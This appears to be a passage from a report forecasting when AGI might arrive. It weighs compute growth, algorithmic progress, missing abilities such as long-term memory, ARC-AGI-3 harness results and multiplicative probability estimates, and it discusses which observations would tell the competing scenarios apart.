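All three models rely on effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* breaks its growth into four factors: how much companies will spend, how much computation a dollar buys, how long developers keep training a model, and algorithmic progress. The first three together give physical compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, so an algorithm that needs half the computation counts the same as twice as many chips.

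This works well for routine improvements, but it treats a discovery that makes something newly possible as if it only reduced the resources needed for something already possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a similar objection to biological anchors, which Scott Alexander considered one of Yudkowsky's two most persuasive arguments. In *Bio Anchors*, an archived excerpt from his review, Alexander says Cotra's approach seems to account for normal progress in algorithms but not for paradigm shifts.

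Another excerpt, *Moore's Law*, replies that a computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, although this would take far more compute than exists. In that sense, even a brilliant new way to play Go only reduces the compute needed for a task that was already possible, so it counts as algorithmic progress.

The reply is correct, but its usefulness to a forecaster depends on how much compute the missing method would save. Suppose physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, so that effective compute grows 15x. If the method would cut the compute needed to train AGI by a factor of 100, developers can make up for not having it with 1.7 years of growth. If it would cut the compute by a factor of 10^20, they need 17 years of growth, by which time they would be using about 760 billion times as much physical compute as at the start. No one will build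 that much, so in practice developers can't reach AGI until someone discovers the method.

The size of a discount can also change with scale. The transformer's advantage grew as developers used more compute, so a timeline model that gave it a fixed discount in 2017 would have undervalued it.

Estimates of past algorithmic progress include the gains from the transformer, so extending them into the future implicitly assumes that advances of that size will keep arriving at the same rate. A modeller may therefore get the average speed of progress roughly right without naming any future discovery. However, the average hides how unevenly discoveries arrive. An efficiency gain of about 1,000-fold in a decade could come from doubling every year or from one breakthrough in the tenth year. The average rate is the same in both cases, but a forecast that assumes steady doubling will understate the uncertainty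 about progress within the decade.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Most recent estimates put algorithmic progress at two to four times a year, although they measure different things.

| Source | Basis | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x |
| Earlier estimate they cite | 22,000-fold gain over the same period | 2.5x |
| 80,000 Hours | Tenfold less compute for the same performance every two years | About 3x |
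| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in METR's time horizons not explained by training compute | 3.5x |

The first two rates are the total gains spread evenly over 11 years. The third comes from *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026. The fourth comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

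Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models in each family share nearly the same algorithms. Their central estimate implies that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They then calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the increase in time horizons that METR measured, and attributed the growth that physical compute didn't explain to algorithms. This approach has the advantage of including tuning after pretraining, but it also counts anything else that lengthened the horizon as algorithmic progress, such as letting models compute for longer when they answer.

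The 95 percent confidence interval for their estimate is about 2x to 37x a year. The other estimates in the table all fall near the lower end, which suggests the highest values are unlikely. But this agreement is limited evidence, because the studies define performance differently and gains over an old architecture depend on the scale at which they are measured.

Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress matters most when physical compute grows slowly. For example, if AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute and physical compute grows 5x a year, AGI would arrive in 4 years with algorithmic progress of 2x a year, or in 3.2 years with 3.5x. If physical compute grows only 1.5x a year, it would take 8.4 or 5.6 years.

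### How long can compute keep growing?

*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that training compute can probably keep growing 4–5x a year until 2030. Training the largest models would then take about 10^29 operations, 1,000 times as many as in 2025. The hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need gigawatts of power. The report finds no clear obstacle in the supply of money, data, electricity or chips, although it regards investment as the largest uncertainty.

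Epoch AI's forecast assumes that the algorithms needed for further scaling, including higher-level innovations such as better long-context memory, already exist or will be discovered along the way. This assumption matters a great deal for mixed scenarios, in which AGI requires both scaling and new paradigms. Epoch AI also says that scaling trends can't be used to predict when general intelligence will arrive, because nobody knows how much more scaling it requires or whether it needs major algorithmic advances. The finding is therefore about whether developers can obtain the compute, and someone who expects AGI in the 2040s could accept it in full.

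80,000 Hours argues that AGI, which it defines as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, will probably either arrive by about 2030 or be delayed by a marked slowdown. It expects the compute available for training to at least triple each year until 2028 and to become much harder to increase soon afterwards.

The main physical limit is chip production. AI companies have bought chips so quickly partly by taking advanced production capacity from other products, such as phones. Their share is now about half, so it can only double once more. After that, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, builds factories. TSMC depends on lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML's maximum output might allow world chip production to grow only 20 percent a year from 2029. If chips also became 30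 percent more efficient each year, available compute would grow a little over 50 percent a year (1.2 × 1.3).

Epoch AI's own figures suggest a similar limit on growth in training compute. It expects the installed stock of AI computing power to grow 2.3x a year, about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. It says training compute can grow faster than the stock because a leading run occupies only about 2.5 percent of it. But if training compute grows 1,000-fold in five years while the stock grows 64-fold, one run will occupy about 39 percent of the stock by 2030, unless runs become much longer. Even if a single developer could obtain that share, the next year's run could hardly grow faster than the stock. Growth of 4–5x a year may therefore be possible until 2030, but it would leave little room for growth at that rate afterward.

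Money looked less of a constraint in late 2026 than it had a year earlier. Epoch AI based its projection on developers' revenue tripling each year. According to 80,000 Hours, revenue from frontier AI grew 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026, reaching about $100 billion a year. That would easily pay for a $10 billion training run. A hundredfold increase beyond the clusters planned for 2028 would cost trillions, which developers could afford only if revenue kept growing at roughly this pace.

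Electricity could become a problem soon after 2028. 80,000 Hours estimates that even if chip sales stay at their current level, AI will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many chips, each using the same amount of energy, would need 40 percent. 80,000 Hours also cites other estimates for 2028 that range from 3.5 to 8.4 percent, so the limit could arrive earlier or later than this. Power is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it, but they would still have to wait for power stations and permits.

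The two sources largely agree up to 2028 but differ about the next two years. 80,000 Hours adds that the AI Futures Project, OpenAI's own projections and a separate Epoch AI model of construction delays all point to a gradual slowdown around then. The case for a slowdown by the early 2030s is strong, but the depth of the slowdown is uncertain because suppliers might respond to trillions of dollars in revenue by expanding much faster than they have so far.

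### How far would a slowdown delay AI?

Slower compute growth can also slow research on algorithms, since researchers need compute to run experiments. Whitfill and colleagues model both effects. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the return to using more of it, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training compute slows equally, growth in the time horizon falls in the same proportion. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

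The comparison of model families somewhat supports this. A single relationship between compute and the horizon, on logarithmic scales, explained 91 percent of the variation within families, and 95 percent after correcting for how well each model balanced its size and training data. But the test covered only two families and showed some flattening at the top.

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, this slowdown delays AI with a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening may suggest, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

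A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the path to them falls in the slow period. If growth drops in year s to a fraction r of its old rate, a milestone originally due in year T arrives (T − s)(1/r − 1) years late. For example, if the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives one year late and one due in 2032 arrives four years late.

The delays could be much shorter because the horizon has grown faster than the forecast assumed. According to 80,000 Hours, leading models could do three-hour tasks at 80 percent reliability in September 2026. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a working month in about two years, just as compute growth begins to slow. The recent trend also casts doubt on the fixed relationship between compute and the horizon. The horizons METR measures have grown about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period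 since 2019, while Whitfill and colleagues found roughly constant growth in OpenAI's research compute up to 2025. The new training methods behind reasoning models may have changed how much each increase in compute lengthens the horizon, and another new method could change it again.

They also assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and that labour does not. This excludes the possibility of AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. In a version that includes human researchers, halving compute growth still reduces growth in the horizon by about 45 percent if hiring continues as before. The effect is smaller in the AI Futures Project's model, which includes both compute and AI labour. When the project rebuilt the model in 2025, projecting slower growth in compute and staff delayed its forecast date for a superhuman coder by about one year.

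### A worked example

Suppose again that AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, AGI arrives after ln(10,000)/ln(15), or 3.4 years. Now suppose that growth slows after two years, when effective compute has risen 225-fold and developers need another 44-fold increase.

| Growth after the first two years | Time to AGI |
|---|---|
| Compute 5x and algorithms 3x a year (no slowdown) | 3.4 years |
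| Compute 1.5x, algorithms 3x | 4.5 years |
| Compute 1.5x, algorithms 1.5x | 6.7 years |
| Compute 1.5x, algorithms 1.3x | 7.6 years |

The last row uses the rule from Whitfill and colleagues that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. The slowdown in compute alone adds about one year, and its effect on algorithmic progress can add another three. A forecaster who expects compute to slow in 2029 but extends the old rate of algorithmic progress will probably forecast AGI too early.

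New methods also save more time after the slowdown. A method that cuts the compute needed for AGI 100-fold saves 1.7 years before the slowdown and 5.7 years once compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow only 1.5x a year. A model that leaves out large discoveries therefore becomes less reliable as scaling slows.

If AGI requires the discovery, the slowdown in compute affects its timing mainly by changing the pace of research. In the earlier mixed scenario, where the discovery took eight years on average from 2027 and scaling it up took two more, the median date for AGI was about 2034.5. If scarce compute halved the yearly rate of discovery from 2030, the median would move to about 2037. If laboratories responded to disappointing returns from scaling by searching harder for alternatives, the median could instead move earlier.

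## Which abilities are missing, and how much new research does each need?

Forecasters who treat a missing discovery as extra compute, or as a random event with some arrival rate, don't have to say what is missing. Others list the abilities AI still lacks and judge how much research each one needs. If even one of these abilities needs a substantial new method, AGI requires new paradigms as well as scaling.

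### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list of abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental test results tend to correlate. Each of the ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score" out of 100.

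Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of task instead of fixing a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, and developers can't simply train a model on the answers. But two graders may give the same system different scores. The totals also depend on the choice of equal weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27 and GPT-5 (2025) at 57. In August 2026, the summary on their website still listed only these two scores, although much stronger models had come out since.

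The breakdown of a score is more informative than the total. Genewein and colleagues say that AI's working memory is already vastly larger than a human's, yet GPT-5 scores only four out of ten for working memory. It earned full marks for text, and all six points it lost were on sound, images and combinations of the two.

### Sorting the gaps by difficulty

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) used the scores to estimate how far away AGI is. Khoja also helped write the definition. They sort advances into three grades: "business-as-usual" research, which improves systems step by step; a "standard breakthrough", which is roughly an evolution of the current paradigm and about as large as the first reasoning models; and a "paradigm shift", as large as the pretrained transformer.

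| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Research still needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Little or none |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Business as usual |
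| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Business as usual |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Business as usual |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Good evidence supports some of these grades. On a test of spatial reasoning called SPACE, the score rose from 43.8 percent for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with 88.9 percent for the average person. Another 15 months at that pace would more than close the gap. Models also score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the puzzles are given as text, which suggests that the weakness is in their perception rather than their reasoning. GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30 percent of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models gave them much less often, so at least one developer already knew how to reduce the problem.

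The evidence is weakest for world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott have no trend to extend here and rely on the general observation that AI progress tends to improve many abilities at once. They acknowledge that LeCun expects world modelling to need more fundamental advances. Hendrycks and colleagues list world models and hallucinations among the "grand challenges" on the way to AGI, which suggests that both need more than business-as-usual research.

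Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company will have released a model scoring at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later cross-post of his essay with Hiscott, he added that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast. A system with no long-term memory storage can't score above 90, so reaching 95 requires the breakthrough as well as the routine work. His forecast is therefore a mixed scenario with a short timeline.

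The score rose by 30 points in the roughly two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate it would reach 95 in the second half of 2028, close to Khoja's median. But none of those 30 points came from memory storage, so the trend is little help in forecasting the part that needs a discovery. If such discoveries arrive at random once every five years on average, the chance of getting one reaches 80 percent only after eight years, in late 2033. For the chance to reach 80 percent by the end of 2030, the average wait must be about 3.2 years, even if everything else is ready. Khoja and Hiscott could reply that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all discussed memory or continual learning in 2025, and that laboratories were spending heavily on it.

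### What the institute's experts said

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made its own list by interviewing experts inside and outside its staff, reviewing the literature and holding a workshop with its research unit, according to Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues in *Understanding AI Trajectories*. AISI published a summary in October 2025. The summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, doesn't name the experts or say how many there were.

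AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that scaling language models will be enough for AGI, because it wanted to study barriers to AGI in the fairly near future. It warns that the results don't represent the full range of opinion. The interviews are therefore poor evidence of how many experts expect a paradigm shift, but the experts' doubts are more informative because they came from people inclined to think that current methods will work.

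AISI counts eight limitations, and its summary discusses six areas of weakness:

- work whose quality is hard to verify;
- tasks that take people a long time;
- messy, complex environments;
- reliability;
- adaptability, or learning on the job;
- original insight.

Most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. They disagreed more about learning after deployment. Some thought AGI was impossible unless models keep improving from experience. AISI also describes less radical remedies, such as longer context windows and quick adjustments to a model's parameters for a particular use. Heitmann and colleagues leave open how much of the remaining progress requires fundamental innovation and how much will come from more compute.

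AISI's list and the AGI score measure distance from different targets. AISI is interested in AI that could automate most cognitive labour, while Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't predict automation. The AGI score has no category for running a business, producing a new scientific idea or making decisions whose results take a year to appear. A model could therefore score 95 in 2028, as Khoja expects, and still fall well short of AISI's standard. A model could also automate a lot of office work but lose points for reacting slowly to sounds.

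A third list, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, includes hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The post's author claims that each needs fundamental research and that language models have made no progress on any of them. The three lists agree much more on what AI does badly than on how hard those weaknesses will be to fix. All three include continual learning and reliability, but Khoja and Hiscott regard the hallucinations that make models unreliable as an engineering problem.

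### Long-term memory and learning after deployment

Long-term memory and learning after deployment overlap but differ. An AI accountant that can find a client's address a month later has long-term memory, while one that gets better at accounting by doing the client's books is learning after deployment. The AGI score puts both under memory storage, with example tasks that include recalling yesterday's shopping list and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week.

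A system could do both of those tasks by searching a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a "capability contortion", which means using a strong ability to hide a weak one. They accept that long contexts and document retrieval can stand in for memory, but say these methods are inefficient and fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. Graders would still have to decide how many points to give a system that passes the tests with notes, and the difference could be up to ten points, enough to determine whether a model reaches 95.

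According to the blog post *Continual Learning*, models in November 2025 could neither update their own parameters after deployment nor manage an external memory in a structured way. The second limitation has since eased. When ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI reasoning, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run code in September 2026, the model kept persistent notes and built small software libraries for individual games.

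Models can also use more text at once. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 96.3 percent on OpenAI's "eight-needle" test of long contexts at lengths of 512,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A million tokens is a large working memory, but an AI worker that read and wrote a total of 200,000 tokens a day would fill it in five days.

Notes, retrieval and longer contexts are all evolutions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more ambitious remedy, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (its parameters) as the model gains experience. One example is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can train while leaving the original ones fixed. Such a module would probably be an evolution too. AISI thinks research on models that adapt their own weights could be an early sign of progress if it moves from laboratory demonstrations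 into real products.

A company that deployed such a module would have to prevent new learning from damaging old skills and stop one client's private information from reaching another. Neither of these practical problems obviously requires a new paradigm. But if no added module can acquire deep new skills, developers may need a different learning procedure, which would be a paradigm shift.

### When does a workaround close a gap?

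ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small, turn-based games without instructions, gives an unusually clear example of a workaround. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan their moves. Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent on another harness, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which shortens long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

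| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

With its earlier reasoning available, Astra did almost as well at the lowest settings as at the highest. On the standard harness, it may have spent much of its effort redoing earlier reasoning. An experiment with an earlier model supports this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. With these two changes, it also thought for less time before each move and produced a sixth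 as much text.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the difference between Astra's two scores to the harness, but that doesn't mean the harness solved the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and still failed most of the public test. Its official score was 7.8 percent, far below Astra's 62.7 percent on the standard harness, so the model had also improved a great deal.

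It also seems fair to let a model keep its thoughts between moves, since people do, but ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. Results from a harness that lets the model write and run programs are harder to compare with people's, because the human testers had no such tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score with such a harness for another model, Claude Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.16 percent. The company's agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. These appear to be the public games, so its score isn't comparable with the official one, which comes from unpublished games.

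The Provider Adapter largely keeps Astra from losing track of what it has learned during a task. OpenAI says it uses the same two features in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so they were not built only for this test. But the adapter doesn't show that Astra can learn from one task to the next. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, says that Astra's learning "dies with the run". After 50 games, Astra would start the next one with no benefit from them unless someone had saved its notes and passed them on.

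Compaction may also work less well over longer periods. If each summary keeps 95 percent of the important details, only about 8 percent of the earliest details remain after 50 summaries. An archive of complete notes avoids this loss, but the model then has to search for the right ones. A forecaster should ask whether a workaround would still succeed on a task 100 times as long. If it would, she can count the gap as closed, regardless of where the system stores its memory. Forecasters can't determine this from ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

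### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how well a system learns from a small amount of experience. A teenager can learn to drive in less than 100 hours, while self-driving cars have needed millions of hours on the road. Language models likewise train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Language models can be much more efficient when they learn from information in their context. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed the level, drawn from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The result is also strong evidence that language models have made some progress on data efficiency.

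However, Astra began the games with everything it had learned from pretraining, and the games have fixed rules and well-defined goals. Its results show that it can apply a great deal of existing knowledge to a new puzzle very quickly, but not that it could learn an unfamiliar profession from a few months of practice.

Continual learning may depend on this second kind of efficiency. A model trained on ten trillion tokens might encounter a million more in its first week at work. That week would add only one part in ten million to its experience, and ordinary training methods might extract very little from it. Continual learning needs only an evolution if notes and long contexts can make up for this. But if a model's parameters have to change substantially in response to a few examples, AI may need a new learning procedure, which would be a paradigm shift.

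### Work that is hard to verify

AISI gives two reasons why it is harder to train models for work that a program can't check. The results of a strategic decision may take years to appear and have many causes, and some work depends on taste or intuition that people can't score objectively.

Progress since the interviews has been uneven. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing math problem. Only a year earlier, AISI's experts had named original insight as a major weakness. But mathematicians can check a proof, so this is progress in a field where training already works well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models still struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems, and that it is uncertain whether further progress will fix such weaknesses. In a 2025 experiment that AISI cites, a Claude model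 ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit.

It would be easiest if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work, because developers might then need no new method. They could also reward a model for answers that people prefer, or train a second model to imitate those people's judgements. This would be an evolution of an existing tuning method. It could work well for essays, which an expert can judge in an hour.

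Neither people nor a second model can tell immediately whether a five-year business plan will work. If training has to wait for the outcome, each attempt yields very little information. A developer could run 10,000 copies of the model at once, but would need 10,000 real businesses for the copies to manage, or a sufficiently realistic simulation. Without either, the model would have to learn a lot from a few slow results. Its weakness at hard-to-verify work would then be partly a lack of sample efficiency, so one new learning method might close both gaps.

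### What happens when the steps are multiplied?

One way to forecast AGI is to list its requirements, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this with ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They forecast AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less, and that was already deployed at scale.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps succeed | Product so far |
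|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Production of chips and power expands enough | 46 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70 percent | 0.7 percent |
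| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90 percent | 0.7 percent |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95 percent | 0.4 percent |

Only three of the ten probabilities are below 50 percent, but multiplying all ten gives 0.4 percent. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each would give 11 percent, and ten with a 90 percent chance would give 35 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a method like theirs is almost bound to produce a low number. They consider whether it could be unfair by ignoring links between the steps or leaving out other routes to the same result.

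A forecast can change a lot if progress on one gap is linked to progress on the others. Suppose AGI needs four gaps to close, and each has a 50 percent chance of closing by 2035. If they are independent, the chance that all four close is 6 percent. Now suppose AI research is equally likely to go well, giving each gap a 90 percent chance, or badly, giving each a 10 percent chance. Each gap still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all four close rises to 33 percent. If the same discovery would close all four, the chance is 50 percent.

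Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they took such links into account by estimating each probability as if the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they expect the world to build chip factories much faster if it is on course for AGI, but they also expect a higher risk of war and regulation. This answers the mathematical objection, since the chance of A and B is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. But people may not be able to imagine nine successes in a row and adjust the tenth estimate by the right amount.

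Critics also argued that a strong result in one area can make up for a weak one in another, as when better algorithms offset slow progress in hardware. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, the chance that all five are is about 3 percent. But if AGI depends on their total, and each varies symmetrically, the chance of an above-average total is 50 percent. The paper's estimate of running costs did allow for such offsets, because it combines a range of possible compute requirements with a range of possible hardware improvements.

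The objection that the forecast omits some routes to AGI is harder to answer. AI might first automate AI research and then help solve the remaining problems, including robotics. It might not even need a faster method of learning than people use. A person can become a researcher after about 20 years of experience, and a system that used the same method at ten times the speed would need about two. The authors responded that real-world feedback would slow training, as it has for self-driving cars, and that algorithms invented in the late 2030s would leave little time before 2043. But they agreed that automating AI research first was a possible route, and they were open to raising their 40 percent estimate.

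The paper's 0.4 percent estimate is also low largely because of how it defines AGI. AI that does most cognitive work doesn't need robots, and it can exist before anyone has built enough chips to deploy it everywhere. The first two steps alone give a 24 percent chance by 2043, before allowing for cost or derailments. The 0.4 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of when AGI will first exist in a laboratory.

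The same arithmetic applies to Khoja and Hiscott's much shorter list. Besides memory storage, six gaps need what they call business-as-usual work. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of closing by the end of 2028, all six would have a 53 percent chance of closing, and the memory breakthrough would have to be 94 percent likely for the overall chance to reach 50 percent. A score of 95 leaves some room for failure, and progress in one ability often helps the others, so Khoja's forecast doesn't require such high odds. But the list includes only gaps noticed by 2025, and AISI warns that new bottlenecks may appear. A forecaster who saw a 20 percent chance that an unlisted gap would delay AGI past 2028 should lower a 50 percent estimate to 40 percent.

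## Which observations would tell the scenarios apart?

Forecasters who agree about what AI does badly can still disagree about whether scaling will fix it. New results should eventually settle the disagreement. A result favours one scenario over another only if it was more likely in that scenario, but people often cite results that were about equally likely in all of them.

To apply Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies her prior probability for each scenario by the likelihood, which is the chance of the observation if that scenario is true. She then rescales the products to add up to 100 percent. Suppose she starts with 40 percent on pure scaling, 40 percent on the mixed scenario and 20 percent on a pure shift. A laboratory then trains a model with ten times as much compute, and she looks at how much better it does on unfamiliar tasks.

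| Scenario | Prior | Likelihood of strong gains | Probability after strong gains | Probability after weak gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure scaling | 40 percent | 0.7 | 54 percent | 25 percent |
| Mixed | 40 percent | 0.5 | 38 percent | 42 percent |
| Pure shift | 20 percent | 0.2 | 8 percent | 33 percent |

Strong gains count heavily against a pure shift but barely separate the other two scenarios, because scaling works in both. One such result moves the odds of pure scaling against the mixed scenario only from 1:1 to 1.4:1. A forecaster would need seven independent results like this to reach 10:1, and results from successive models at the same few laboratories are not independent.

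An ability that does not improve would distinguish the scenarios better. Suppose the larger model is no better at learning on the job. She might give this a 20 percent chance under pure scaling, 80 percent in the mixed scenario and 90 percent under a pure shift. If the two results are independent within each scenario, her probabilities for the three scenarios after seeing both are about 22, 63 and 14 percent, in that order. We would expect broad gains with one persistent gap in the mixed scenario.

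### Newman's fast and slow scenarios

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) lists concrete signals to watch and describes the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that Newman finds plausible. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans at more than 95 percent of economic activity, including any new jobs. He wrote during the excitement that followed OpenAI's first reasoning models.

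On the slow path, enlarging models and datasets alone no longer brings worthwhile gains. Reasoning models keep improving, but mainly on self-contained problems with clear answers, and agents remain unreliable. Fixing this takes breakthroughs as large as the transformer or the first reasoning models. Such breakthroughs come only every few years, even though AI makes the researchers looking for them about twice as fast. By 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone but has not drastically changed the world.

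On the fast path, developers generate their own training data, so compute can substitute for data and talent. AI does most of the work of designing and running experiments. Breakthroughs let systems keep their own notes and to-do lists, learn continuously, and handle messy problems that people can't separate from their context. Even then, Newman has trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without a run of good luck.

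If the world were on the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

| Newman's indicator | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning improves steadily, including on tasks without clear answers | Fast gains, clearest where a program can check the answer |
| Agents work coherently for hours and resist trickery | Much longer tasks, but reliability is still a weakness |
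| Ordinary users give AI longer and longer tasks | Revenue has grown about fivefold a year, which is indirect evidence |
| A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably by the end of 2025 | Disputed |
| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | Yes |
| At least one breakthrough a year as large as reasoning models | No agreed example since 2024 |

The evidence on long tasks is strong, but it is limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI completing very large software tasks, with estimates of up to several years of human work if the AI can spend about what a person would cost. The estimated length is much shorter at 90 percent reliability. Newman also hoped for scores above those of human specialists on very hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Sarma and colleagues report that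 the best score on that test rose from about 8 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, still far short of his standard.

Both of Newman's paths require further breakthroughs, so this report classes both as mixed scenarios. His indicators mostly measure the speed of progress, and a fast mixed scenario can look much like pure scaling. The exception is the row on breakthroughs, because if AI met every other indicator without any new technique, that would be evidence for pure scaling. Since early 2025, AI has become able to complete longer tasks with no agreed breakthrough behind the improvement. This is some evidence for pure scaling, unless a laboratory has made a breakthrough and kept it secret.

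Newman agrees with Sarma and colleagues that the most important signal is probably how much AI is speeding up AI research, which outsiders may not be able to see. One commenter on his post gave a 20 percent chance that by January 2027 AI would help researchers at a leading company as much as if they all worked ten times faster. Another replied that research taste and compute for experiments are the real limits, and expected a twofold gain at most. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled is closer to the second commenter's figure. But the commenters were predicting gains in researchers' output, and doubling the pace of progress may take much more than doubling that output.

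Researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are a poor substitute for measurement. In the METR trial, programmers were 19 percent slower with an AI assistant but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

### RAND's ten-billion-dollar test

Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. When they wrote, in early 2026, leading runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. They would test whether the resulting models can handle reasoning problems unlike their training data, questions about cause and effect, and problems that take many steps. Robust performance on these tests would support the view that scaling is enough, while continued brittleness would strengthen the case for a new architecture. They don't regard better benchmark scores as decisive, because both sides expect them.

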